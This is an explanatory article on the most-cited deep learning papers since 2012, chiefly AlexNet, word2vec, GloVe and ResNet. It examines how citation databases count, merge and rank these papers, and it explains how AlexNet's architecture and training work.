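# AlexNet, word embeddings and ResNet: the most-cited AI papers since 2012 and what they show about the field

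## What do citation counts measure, and what is deep learning?

Deep learning is a branch of AI in which a program with many layers of simple units learns a task from examples. A few deep learning papers published since 2012 rank among the most-cited works in any science. AlexNet, a program that recognises objects in photographs, dates from 2012. Researchers at Google released word2vec, a method for turning words into lists of numbers, in 2013, and a Stanford University group released a related method, GloVe, in 2014. Microsoft researchers released ResNet, an image-recognition network with far more layers than AlexNet, in 2015. In April 2025 the journal *Nature* ranked the 25 most-cited papers of the twenty-first century using five databases, and AlexNet came eighth, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. How much such a ranking shows about AI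 research depends on what a citation records and who counted the citations.

### Why authors cite

A citation is an entry in one work's reference list that points to an earlier work. A paper's citation count is the number of later works that list it, as recorded in a given database on a given date. Each of those works adds one to the count, whether its author discusses the paper on every page, mentions it once in passing, or cites it to say that it is wrong.

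Authors cite earlier papers for many reasons. They may have used a paper's method or data, compared their own results with it, or wanted to give the reader some background. Some citations are courtesies to a colleague, a supervisor or a likely reviewer. Bornmann and Daniel (2008), in *What do citation counts measure?*, reviewed about 30 studies of citing behaviour and found that scientists do not cite only to acknowledge an intellectual debt. They considered the evidence weak because the studies varied widely in design and were hard to replicate, but concluded that motives are not so random that counts are useless as a measure of impact. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What do citation counts measure?*, updated the review with 41 studies published from 2006 to 2018.

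Citing a method can become a convention. The physicist Kieron Burke co-wrote a 1996 paper on calculating how electrons interact in materials, which was the fourth most-cited work in papers published in 2023. Van Noorden (2025) reports in *Science's golden oldies* that Burke doubts many of the people citing it have read it. The field has several competing approximations, so researchers cite a paper to show which one they used. Similarly, an AI researcher who writes "we used a ResNet" needs to cite the ResNet paper, whether or not they have read it. Citation counts for such papers are therefore good evidence that researchers use the methods, but only weak evidence that they read the papers.

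Papers can also leave out citations they should include. Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-author of a 1997 paper on long short-term memory (LSTM), an early neural network for modelling language, told Van Noorden that some of the most famous AI papers failed to cite the original work. Schmidhuber has a stake in that dispute, but in any field credit goes to the paper people usually cite, which may not be the first to present the idea.

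Some less scrupulous researchers have also learnt to manipulate raw citation counts, according to the information scientist Alberto Martín Martín, who calls the counts "crude metrics" in Scientific American's *'Godfather of AI' Breaks Major Science Research Record*. This probably matters little for the most-cited papers. A few dozen traded citations can lift an obscure paper, but they would make almost no difference to a total of 100,000.

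### Five databases, five totals

A citation database collects the reference lists it can get, matches each reference to a record and counts the matches. No database has every reference list, so none can count every citation. The oldest began in 1964 as the Science Citation Index and went online in 1997 as Web of Science. Elsevier's Scopus and Google Scholar both opened in late 2004, and the company Digital Science launched Dimensions in 2018. OpenAlex, which is free and open, launched in January 2022 to replace Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue that Microsoft had discontinued.

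Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2021) measured how much six citation databases differ in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*. In May and June 2019, they collected every citing work each database listed for 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006 in 252 subject categories, which gave about 3.07 million citations. The last column below gives their results for engineering and computer science. The record counts for OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science come from Culbert, Hobert and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus*.

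| Database | What it takes in | Records | Share of all citations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Anything that looks academic and that its crawlers can reach | Well over 300 million (outside estimates) | 88% |
| OpenAlex | Journals, preprint servers, repositories and other open sources | 243 million (2023) | 63% (Microsoft Academic, built on the same catalogue) |
| Scopus | A selected list of publications, without preprints | 66 million (2023) | 61% |
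| Dimensions | Journals, preprints and other material | 105 million (2020) | 54% |
| Web of Science | A selected list of publications | 71 million (2023) | 48% |

On these averages, a computing paper with 880 citations in Google Scholar would have about 610 in Scopus and 480 in Web of Science. Google Scholar's counts are the highest because it indexes almost everything, including books and preprints (papers that authors post publicly before or without formal publication). Across all subjects, 26% of the citations appeared only in Google Scholar. That figure may be slightly too high because Martín-Martín and colleagues did not remove duplicate entries within a single database, and both Google Scholar and Scopus are known to contain them.

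The number of records in a database is a poor guide to the number of citations. In 2023 OpenAlex held more than three times as many records as Web of Science but only slightly more references, 1.85 billion against 1.77 billion. This is partly because OpenAlex stores a reference only if it points to a work in its own catalogue, while Web of Science and Scopus store all references. When Culbert and colleagues compared 16.8 million recent works held by all three databases, and counted only references to works inside each database, OpenAlex had about as many references as the other two.

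The gaps between databases also vary widely from paper to paper. Van Noorden gives the range of counts in Web of Science, OpenAlex and Scopus for the works cited most in 2023. A medical guideline on reporting systematic reviews had between 13,115 and 13,443 citations, while the LSTM paper had between 2,394 and 12,355. The reason for the LSTM paper's wide range is not obvious, since it appeared in an ordinary journal. *Nature* dealt with such gaps by ranking the works separately in each database and ordering them by their median rank, so that one odd count could not decide a paper's place.

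Conference papers are a particular problem, because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences and some databases favour journals. Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez (2024), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications*, searched one journal-centred part of Web of Science for documents that mention artificial intelligence and have at least 100 citations. Of the 3,044 they found, only 5.1% were proceedings papers. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* supplied the most articles, 39, but *Theriogenology*, on animal reproduction, supplied 35 and the *Journal of Dairy Science* 33, probably because "AI" also stands for artificial insemination, a meaning the researchers had tried to exclude. A list of top AI papers from a source like this would have little in common with the one in *Nature*.

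Counts from the same database can also change when its software does. OpenAlex (2025) rebuilt its whole system in November 2025 and added 190 million works. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the data from before and after the rebuild for works published from 2018 to 2024. References in journal articles from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a large publisher of computing research, rose by 15%. The number of records filed under conferences fell by 42%.

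### One paper with two records

AlexNet's citation total depends on whether a database combines two versions of the same paper. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* at the conference now called NeurIPS. They republished the paper under the same title in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017). Some later authors cite the conference paper and others cite the reprint.

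Databases differ in how they treat a preprint and its published version. Google Scholar merges the two and pools their citations. Crossref, the agency that registers identifiers for most journal articles, treats them as separate items to cite, according to a user in *Help*, a thread on the OpenAlex forum (Kramer and Henrique, 2024). OpenAlex's *Works Overview* explains that the database gathers every copy of a work it can find and tries to match the copies into one record.

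The matching for AlexNet seems to have changed recently. In July 2025, AnswerThis's profile page for Geoffrey E. Hinton, which appears to take its figures from OpenAlex, listed the 2012 paper with 68,605 citations and the reprint with 33,643, a total of 102,248. By May 2026 the page had a single entry, dated 2017, with 75,677. Hugging Face's *openalex scraper*, a table of OpenAlex records, has almost the same number, 75,716. The total probably fell by more than 26,000 partly because some citing papers had been counted twice, once under each record. The rebuilding of OpenAlex may also have altered other matches, but how much each contributed is unclear. Scinapse, a smaller index, still has a separate record for the 2012 paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues, with about 52,400 citations.

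Merging the records can change a ranking. In July 2025 AlexNet's 2012 record was just behind *Deep learning*, a 2015 review article by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, which had 68,822 citations. Adding the reprint's citations would have put AlexNet far ahead. In the merged figures of May 2026, the review leads again, with 80,958 citations to AlexNet's 75,677. In the *Nature* ranking, however, AlexNet is eighth and the review is sixteenth.

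The merged record also carries the identifier and year of the paper's reprint, probably because OpenAlex keeps one identifier for each work and gives priority to one that a publisher has registered with Crossref. Anyone who searches OpenAlex for the most-cited papers of 2012 will therefore miss AlexNet.

### Normalisation

Even a perfect count would favour papers in large and growing fields. Suppose the papers a field publishes in one year contain 1 million references, and one in every thousand is to the same well-known paper. That paper gains 1,000 citations that year. If the field's papers contain 2 million references ten years later, and one in a thousand is still to the well-known paper, it gains 2,000. Its yearly count has doubled, but its share of the field's references is the same. AI has grown a great deal since 2012, so this matters for every paper discussed here.

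Normalisation corrects for the effect by dividing a paper's citation count by the average for papers from the same field and publication year. If comparable papers average 10 citations in the earlier year and keep their share of the references, they average 20 in the later one. The well-known paper then scores 100 in both years (1,000 ÷ 10 and 2,000 ÷ 20). OpenAlex publishes a score of this kind, and its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports a correction that makes the average exactly 1.0 within any group of comparable papers.

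A normalised score is only as accurate as the labels used to calculate it. Because AlexNet is dated 2017, it is compared with papers that had five fewer years to collect citations than those from 2012, so its score is probably too high. The *Nature* ranking uses raw counts, so it does not adjust for the size of a field.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program built of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 4 and −1, a unit using this function computes 8 − 3 and outputs 5. With weights of 1 and −1, it computes 2 − 3 and outputs 0. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the simple function, any stack of layers could do no more than a single layer can. In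 a network that classifies images, the first layer receives the colour values of the pixels and the last layer produces one score for each category.

All the skill of the network lies in its weights, and AlexNet has 60 million of them. Nobody could set so many by hand. Training starts from random weights and shows the network examples for which the right answer is known. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's answers are. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. As a rule:

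new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Take a network with a single weight, *w*, whose answer is *w* times its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6 and *w* starts at 1. The network answers 2, so the loss, taken as the square of the error, is 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, so raising *w* will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, *w* becomes 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.6. The answer is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. The next step takes *w* to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to the correct value, 3. Training a large network repeats this process over many small batches of examples, adjusting millions of weights at once.

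Backpropagation computes all those slopes in one backward pass. It starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer towards the input, reusing at each layer what it computed for the layer above. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Nudging each weight in turn and running the network again would take 60 million runs for a single step of training AlexNet.

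Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in a 1986 paper. The May 2026 AnswerThis profile lists 30,617 citations for it, about 40% of AlexNet's total, even though AlexNet and nearly all later deep learning depend on the method. Few researchers feel the need to cite a source for something in every textbook, so citation counts can understate the influence of the most basic ideas.

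### Features before 2012

A feature is a property of the input that helps to decide the answer. Whiskers would be a useful feature for recognising a cat, but a computer receives only a grid of pixel values, so the system has to compute features from the pixels. Until 2012 most systems for recognising objects relied on features that researchers had designed. One popular method divided a picture into small patches and recorded the directions in which the brightness of each patch changed most sharply. It then summarised the patches as one long list of numbers, and a standard statistical classifier learned to sort these lists into categories. Most of the learning happened in this last step, so if the designers had left out something that mattered, such as a texture or a combination of shapes, the classifier could not recover it.

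In deep learning, the same training process sets the weights of every layer, including the early ones that turn pixels into features. Early layers typically learn to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to textures and parts of objects. Networks that learned their own features could already read handwritten digits in the 1990s. But most computer vision researchers doubted that the approach would work on ordinary photographs with many kinds of object, and they lacked a common test large enough to find out.

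### The ImageNet contest and top-5 error

ImageNet provided that test. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced it in 2009 as a collection of internet photographs that paid online workers had sorted by the object shown. It grew to more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, its makers ran a yearly contest on a smaller part of it, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The categories included more than a hundred dog breeds, so systems had to make fine distinctions as well as broad ones. Entrants ran their systems on a separate set of test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. This made the contest a benchmark, a fixed task and dataset on which anyone can score a system and compare it with others.

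The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among the five categories that the system rated most likely. Guessing at random among 1,000 categories would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. The organisers allowed five guesses because many photographs show several objects but carry only one label, so a system that answers "table" for a picture labelled "bowl" may have correctly identified another object in it. The stricter top-1 error counts only the first guess.

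In the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues report that AlexNet had a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 contest data. The figures in the abstract on the conference's website are 39.7% and 18.9%, so the versions of this paper differ in their reported results as well as their citations.

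## Which AI papers lead the citation rankings?

ResNet leads *Nature*'s ranking of the century's most-cited papers, and seven other AI papers are in the top 25. *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (Pearson, Ledford and colleagues, 2025) presents the ranking. *Nature* published it alongside lists of the works cited most in 2023 and the most-cited works of all time. Word2vec and GloVe are not in the top 25.

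### The century's top 25

Pearson and colleagues ordered the papers by median rank, the middle value of a paper's ranks in the five databases. A paper ranked first in three databases, fourth in another and fifth in the last has a median rank of one, so a paper can top the list without leading in every database.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, in which He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) presented ResNet, ranked first. Bela reports in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo* that the ResNet paper's citation count ranged from 103,756 to 254,074 depending on the database. The higher figure probably comes from Google Scholar.

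The blog post *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (2025) lists the AI papers from the ranking of the same title. The table follows the post's order, and the post gives approximate places for three of the papers.

| Paper | Year | What it provides | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 2016 | A very deep image-recognition network | 1 |
| Random forests | 2001 | A method that combines many decision trees | 6 |
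| Attention is all you need | 2017 | The transformer, the network design behind today's language models | 7 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | An image-recognition network | 8 |
| U-Net | 2015 | A network that outlines structures in medical images | 11 to 15 |
| scikit-learn | 2011 | A free software library for machine learning | 11 to 15 |
| Deep learning | 2015 | A review of the field | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | The dataset of labelled photographs | 17 to 25 |

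Only four of these papers introduce a neural network: ResNet, the transformer paper, AlexNet and U-Net. Random forests instead use many decision trees, each a series of simple questions about the data. The trees are trained on different random samples and vote on the answer. Most of the methods in scikit-learn are also older than deep learning or separate from it. The ranking is therefore evidence of the success of machine learning in general, not only of deep learning. Three of the four neural networks process images, and two of those were trained on ImageNet photographs.

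The other six works in the top ten come from outside AI. They are a method for measuring gene activity, a guide to finding themes in interviews and other texts, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, a history of some crystallography software and two sets of global cancer statistics.

A later *Nature* news item, in the version that Scientific American reprinted in November 2025, put eight machine-learning papers in the top ten. The April ranking has four, in first, sixth, seventh and eighth place, as noted in another blog post, *The most-cited papers of the first quarter of the 21st century* (2025). The whole top 25 contains eight AI papers, so the figure in the news item was probably meant for that longer list. New citations are unlikely to explain the difference, because four of the six works from other fields would have had to drop out of the top ten within seven months.

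Even the figure of eight depends on which papers count as AI rather than statistics. *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* lists nine AI papers because it includes one on lme4, a program for fitting statistical models to grouped data, such as repeated measurements of the same patients. Most researchers would call that statistics. Random forests are harder to classify, since their inventor was a statistician but machine learning textbooks routinely cover them.

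### What researchers cited in 2023

Citation totals for the whole century favour papers that have had many years to collect them. A single year's references better show what researchers were using at the time. Van Noorden reports that, for the first companion list, three specialists in citation data went through tens of millions of references in papers from 2023, the most recent complete year. *Nature* again used median ranks, this time from three databases, and included cited works of any age.

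ResNet came first again, with between 19,826 and 33,339 citations, or 54 to 91 a day. The lowest of its three counts was higher than the highest count of every other work in the top ten except a set of global cancer statistics, which had up to 24,830.

Three other AI papers were in the top ten. "Attention is all you need" came third, with 9,395 to 19,348 citations. "Random forests" came eighth, with 6,266 to 12,294, and the 1997 LSTM paper came tenth. AI papers took four of the ten places, as they did in the century ranking, but AlexNet was not among them. Many of the citations that put AlexNet eighth for the century probably date from earlier years, when it was the usual paper to cite for image recognition with deep networks. The LSTM paper is too old for the century ranking, so a reader who saw only that ranking would get the impression that researchers had stopped citing the older neural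 network papers.

Citations can also grow rapidly outside AI. Kieron Burke's 1996 physics paper, in fourth place, gained a quarter of all its citations in the two years before *Nature*'s study, according to the Dimensions database. At a steady rate, it would have gained about 7% of them in that time. Burke attributes the surge to universities and companies around the world investing in new materials. A high yearly count can therefore reflect rapid growth in the field that uses a method, even if the method has hardly changed.

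### How close is ResNet to the all-time record?

ResNet did not top *Nature*'s all-time list in April 2025. Van Noorden reports that Burke's paper was fourth and another 1996 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons was eighth.

ResNet leads the list for this century and should be ninth or higher on the all-time list, based on the ranks of a biology paper. The paper on DESeq2, a 2014 program for comparing gene activity, ranks 26th of all time and 18th for this century, according to *The usefulness of tools*, a news page from a group at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Of the 25 works ahead of it on the all-time list, 17 should therefore be from this century and eight from before. Only those eight older works can be ahead of ResNet. This assumes that the two lists are consistent, which is likely but not certain because both depend on median ranks.

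*Nature*'s analysis suggested that ResNet could top the all-time list within five years, by 2030, according to Bela. OpenAlex's counts offer a rough check. AnswerThis' profile of ResNet's first author, *Kaiming He*, appears to use OpenAlex data. It listed 187,421 citations for the paper in a copy from May 2025 and 224,036 by July 2026, a gain of about 36,600 in fourteen months, or roughly 31,000 a year. OpenAlex's rebuild in November 2025 may have added some of these. Another page that appears to use OpenAlex data listed 217,467 citations in April 2026, which implies growth of about 26,000 a year from then to July. An extract of OpenAlex records from August 2026 has 224,554.

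The most-cited paper in OpenAlex is currently a 1951 paper on measuring protein, with 328,252 citations in ResearchBoard's *Most-cited papers*. ResNet needs about 104,000 more citations to match it. At the rates above, that would take three to four years, or slightly longer if the protein paper keeps gaining citations. The forecast looks reasonable so far.

But the protein paper may no longer hold the record by then. *Using thematic analysis in psychology*, from 2006, is second on ResearchBoard's list with 306,728 citations, 82,000 more than ResNet, and was gaining between 10,660 and 17,347 a year in 2023. If both papers keep to these rates, ResNet will overtake it in OpenAlex in four to nine years. For now, ResNet is not the most-cited paper published since 2000 by OpenAlex's count alone. It is first in the *Nature* ranking because that ranking combines five databases, and perhaps also because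 OpenAlex's counts have changed since.

ResNet's OpenAlex count would put it sixth on ResearchBoard's list, but it does not appear near the top. Burke's paper is fifth with 228,043 citations, and the paper in sixth place has 200,843. ResNet is probably missing because ResearchBoard leaves out conference papers. Every work near the top of the list appeared in a journal, whereas ResNet appeared at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). OpenAlex users can restrict results this way with two settings, one for articles and one for journals, as described in OpenAlex's *Searching*. ResearchBoard's list is useful for the citation counts of individual journal papers, but it is a poor guide to AI's position because it omits the field's most-cited work.

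Microsoft's citation figure for ResNet is much higher than OpenAlex's. In June 2026 the paper won the Longuet-Higgins Prize, which CVPR awards for research with lasting impact, and Microsoft Research's *ResNet has received the Longuet-Higgins Prize at CVPR 2026* (2026) put its citations at over 320,000. The company did not name a database, but Google Scholar is the most likely source. The figure almost certainly comes from a different database than the protein paper's 328,252. Within OpenAlex, the protein paper leads ResNet by more than 100,000 citations.

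Rankless' *Kaiming He* gives ResNet a considerably lower count of 132,108 "indexed citations", probably because the site counts citations from a narrower set of works. The highest of these recent figures is about 2.4 times the lowest, nearly the same ratio as in *Nature*'s analysis.

### Papers that the Nature ranking misses

In the August 2026 extract from OpenAlex, AlexNet has 75,716 citations, about a third of ResNet's total. The 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, has 84,794. The paper that presented VGG, an image-recognition network with up to 19 layers, is also from 2014 and has 75,548. Neither 2014 paper is in *Nature*'s top 25.

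The two papers are probably missing from the ranking because of how they were published, which has little to do with how often researchers use them. Both circulated mainly as preprints, which selective databases treat differently from journal articles. *Nature* uses each paper's median rank across five databases, so a paper that does badly in three of them gets a low median rank even if it is near the top in the other two. The ranking is therefore more reliable evidence that the papers on it are heavily cited than that no others are.

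*Nature*'s list also gives AlexNet's date as 2017, the year a magazine reprinted the paper. If some databases supplied only the reprint's citations, AlexNet may be ranked too low.

OpenAlex has different errors. The same extract lists a 2023 paper on tutoring software with 77,290 citations and a 2018 paper on health supplements with 45,817. Neither total is credible for a paper with that title. The health paper's record has the date on which Google researchers posted the paper on BERT, a widely used language model, so its citations almost certainly belong to the BERT paper. The tutoring paper's citations probably belong to "Attention is all you need", which is otherwise missing from the top of the extract. Anyone searching such data by title would miss two of the most important papers on language.

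Some other papers still have two records. A 2015 paper on batch normalisation, a technique that makes deep networks easier to train, has 24,402 citations in one record and 15,695 in the other. A combined record would have about 40,000, minus any citing works counted in both.

When Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez instead selected papers by keyword in Web of Science, a paper on generative adversarial networks ranked first. In this method, one network produces artificial data, such as pictures of faces, and a second is trained to distinguish it from real data. The original 2014 paper has more than 105,000 citations in Google Scholar, according to Scientific American, but it is not in *Nature*'s top 25.

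The wording of abstracts probably decided this result. The abstracts of AlexNet and ResNet describe layers, images and error rates, but do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". A 2020 reprint of the adversarial networks paper begins its abstract by calling the method a kind of artificial intelligence algorithm. That reprint appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, which had also reprinted AlexNet three years earlier, so the type of publication does not explain why the adversarial networks paper came first and AlexNet did not. ResNet was also at a disadvantage because it is a conference paper, and the part of Web of Science that the study searched contains few of them.

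Keyword searches work best in fields whose authors name the field in their papers. Researchers who build image-recognition systems usually have no reason to mention AI, but economists and doctors who apply those systems often do, so a keyword search tends to find more of the applied papers. A ranking based on such a search measures citations to papers that mention AI, which may not be the papers that AI researchers rely on most.

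### Where word embeddings stand

Papers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, have far fewer citations than those on the image networks. Google's researchers described word2vec in two papers in 2013. Academic Influence's profile of Tomáš Mikolov, the first author, lists *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* with 25,689 citations. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), which improved one of the word2vec methods, has 29,321. Academic Influence does not say where its counts come from or when it collected them.

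The two counts add up to 55,010, but fewer works than that cite word2vec, because many cite both papers. Publishing the method in two parts probably lowered its rank, since each paper is ranked separately, but is unlikely to have kept it out of *Nature*'s top ten. Even the combined figure is well below AlexNet's 75,716, though this comparison is rough because the numbers may come from different databases.

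The second paper by Mikolov and colleagues has 18,086 citations in what appears to be OpenAlex data, about 11,000 fewer than on Academic Influence. A duplicate record, like the one for batch normalisation, could explain part of the gap. ResNet has about twelve times the lower figure.

Word2vec's 18,086 citations are still a high count for a paper on language. In the August 2026 extract, a 2014 paper on translating sentences with neural networks has 13,365, a 2019 paper on embeddings for whole sentences has 11,310, and FastText, a successor to word2vec that builds words from smaller pieces, has 9,838. All three are well known and routinely cited. BERT and the transformer paper have several times as many citations as word2vec, so word2vec leads only among earlier or more specialised work on language.

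The papers on both methods also rank first at their own conferences. In its March 2026 edition, Paper Digest, which ranks research papers by influence, placed the word2vec paper by Mikolov and colleagues first for NeurIPS 2013. NeurIPS covers all of machine learning, so the paper ranked above work on images and other subjects as well as on language.

The same edition ranks GloVe first among papers from the 2014 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, one of the main meetings on computers and language, where Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) presented the method in *Glove*. This is a much narrower achievement than a place in *Nature*'s top 25, since each paper is compared only with others from the same meeting and year. But the narrower comparison also removes much of the advantage that older papers and larger fields have in raw counts. Word2vec and GloVe each ranked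 first in their group, as ResNet does in the century ranking.

### The most-cited researcher

Deep learning also leads when citations are counted by person. On 27 October 2025 Mila, the Montreal AI institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, announced that he had passed one million citations on Google Scholar. Mila's *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025) calls him the first living scientist to do so, while a news item in Scientific American calls him the first person. Mila's claim is safer because Google Scholar also counts citations to authors who have died.

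A researcher's citation total depends more on having many well-cited papers than on having a single exceptional one. Bengio is an author of only one paper in *Nature*'s top 25, the 2015 deep learning review, while Geoffrey Hinton is an author of two, according to the University of Toronto. The adversarial networks paper, one of Bengio's most cited, accounts for about a tenth of his million citations. Kaiming He's citations are far more concentrated. His July 2026 AnswerThis profile lists 555,871 citations across 164 publications, and about 40% of the citations are to ResNet. His next most-cited paper, on detecting objects in photographs, has 54,706, about three times the OpenAlex figure for word2vec's second paper.

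## What did AlexNet do in 2012?

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It learned its features from the photographs, while all the other teams in the classification contest relied on features that researchers had designed. Krizhevsky and colleagues built the network with eight layers of learned weights, five convolutional and three fully connected.

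### Convolution and pooling

In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every number in the layer before it, which is impractical for images. The course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* give the example of a colour picture 200 pixels wide and 200 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a single unit would need 120,000 weights. The network would also have to learn to recognise the same edge separately in each part of the picture.

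A convolutional layer instead uses filters, which are small grids of weights that each cover one patch of the picture at a time. The layer multiplies each number in the patch by the weight at the same position and adds up the results. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. For example, if a row of brightness values is 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9 and the filter's weights are −1, 0, 1, the first total is −2 + 0 + 2 = 0 and the second is −2 + 0 + 9 = 7. The full output is 0, 7, 7, 0, which is high only where the brightness jumps. The same three weights would detect such an edge anywhere in the row.

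AlexNet's filters work in two dimensions, and training sets their weights. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs in the picture. Filters in the next layer cover patches of many maps at once, so they can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet at a corner.

AlexNet shrinks the maps by pooling after the first, second and fifth layers. It takes a block of 3 × 3 neighbouring values, keeps only the largest and moves two positions along to the next block. Pooling has no weights to learn. It discards some information about exactly where a pattern occurs, so a small shift of the object often makes little difference to the result.

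### The eight layers

The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in all three colours, and moves them four pixels at a time. The number of positions in each direction is:

(image width − filter width) ÷ step + 1

Krizhevsky and colleagues give the image width as 224 pixels, but that would produce 54.25 filter positions across the image, which is impossible. The course notes use 227, which gives (227 − 11) ÷ 4 + 1 = 55. The first layer's output therefore has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 values. The original paper gives this total as 253,440. The 2017 reprint corrects it but leaves the width at 224.

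The table shows what happens to a picture as it passes through the network. Pooling reduces the maps from 55 positions wide to 27 after the first layer, to 13 after the second and to 6 after the fifth.

| Layer | Filters or units | Output before pooling | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,848 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,200 |
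| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,552 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,368 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

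A formula called softmax turns the last layer's 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Nearly all of AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights are in the fully connected layers, and the five convolutional layers together have less than 4%. Each of the 96 filters in the first convolutional layer has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, for a total of 34,848. The layer would need about 105 million if it used different weights at every position. The first fully connected layer connects each of the 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 values from the last pooling step to 4,096 units, which takes 37.7 million weights. That is 62% of the network's total and more than 1,000 times as many as in the first convolutional layer.

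Most of the computing, however, happens in the convolutional layers, as Johnson (2019) shows in *Lecture 8*, from a University of Michigan course. The first convolutional layer does about 105 million multiplications per picture because it uses each of its weights at 3,025 positions, while the first fully connected layer uses each weight once and does about 38 million.

The convolutional layers have few weights, but they also matter to the network's accuracy. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the top-1 error by about two percentage points, which Krizhevsky and colleagues took as evidence that depth was essential to the result.

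The first-layer filters learned to detect the usual edges and patches of colour. In every training run, without anyone having designed it, the filters on one of the two graphics cards became almost insensitive to colour, while those on the other responded mainly to colour.

### What each ingredient added

Krizhevsky and colleagues described four unusual features of the design, from the one they considered most important to the least. The first was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The standard choice had been a smooth curve such as tanh, which flattens out as the total grows. Gradient descent hardly changes the weights where the curve is flat, because the slope there is close to zero. At a total of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, while that of a ReLU is 1.

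The AlexNet paper compared ReLUs with tanh on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. A four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with tanh. This was a gain in speed rather than accuracy, but speed mattered because AlexNet took five to six days to train even with ReLUs. If the same ratio held, each run with tanh would have taken about a month, leaving little room for trial and error.

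The second feature was training on two graphics cards (GPUs), which suit neural networks because they carry out many simple calculations at once. A single card had only 3 GB of memory, too little for a network of this size, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the filters on each card and had the cards exchange results only at certain layers. As a result, the filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers take input from only half of the previous layer's maps.

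The two-card version of AlexNet had a top-1 error 1.7 percentage points lower, and a top-5 error 1.2 points lower, than a one-card network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. The error fell because the second card made a larger network possible. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because the smaller network kept the large fully connected layers and so had about as many weights in total.

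Local response normalisation came third. It divides each value by an amount that grows when nearby filters also respond strongly at the same position. With AlexNet's settings, a value of 100 becomes about 44 if the four neighbouring filters give zero, but only about 23 if they all give 100. The normalisation lowered the top-1 error by 1.4 percentage points and the top-5 error by 1.2.

The fourth feature was overlapping pooling. Earlier networks usually pooled separate blocks, but AlexNet's blocks are three positions wide and start two positions apart, so neighbouring blocks share a row or column. This reduced top-1 error by only 0.4 percentage points and top-5 error by 0.3.

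The other two ingredients were meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. This was a serious risk because AlexNet had about 50 times as many weights as training images. One ingredient was data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the images. Krizhevsky and colleagues cut random squares of 224 × 224 pixels from images of 256 × 256 and mirrored them. By their count, this made the training set 2,048 times larger, although the copies were very similar. They give no error rate without this step, but report that overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network. They also varied the colours slightly, because a change in lighting doesn't change what an object is, and this lowered the top-1 error by more than one percentage point.

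The network also used several versions of each picture in testing. It averaged its predictions for five crops (the four corners and the centre) and their mirror images. This reduced the top-5 error on the 2010 contest data from 18.3% to 17.0%.

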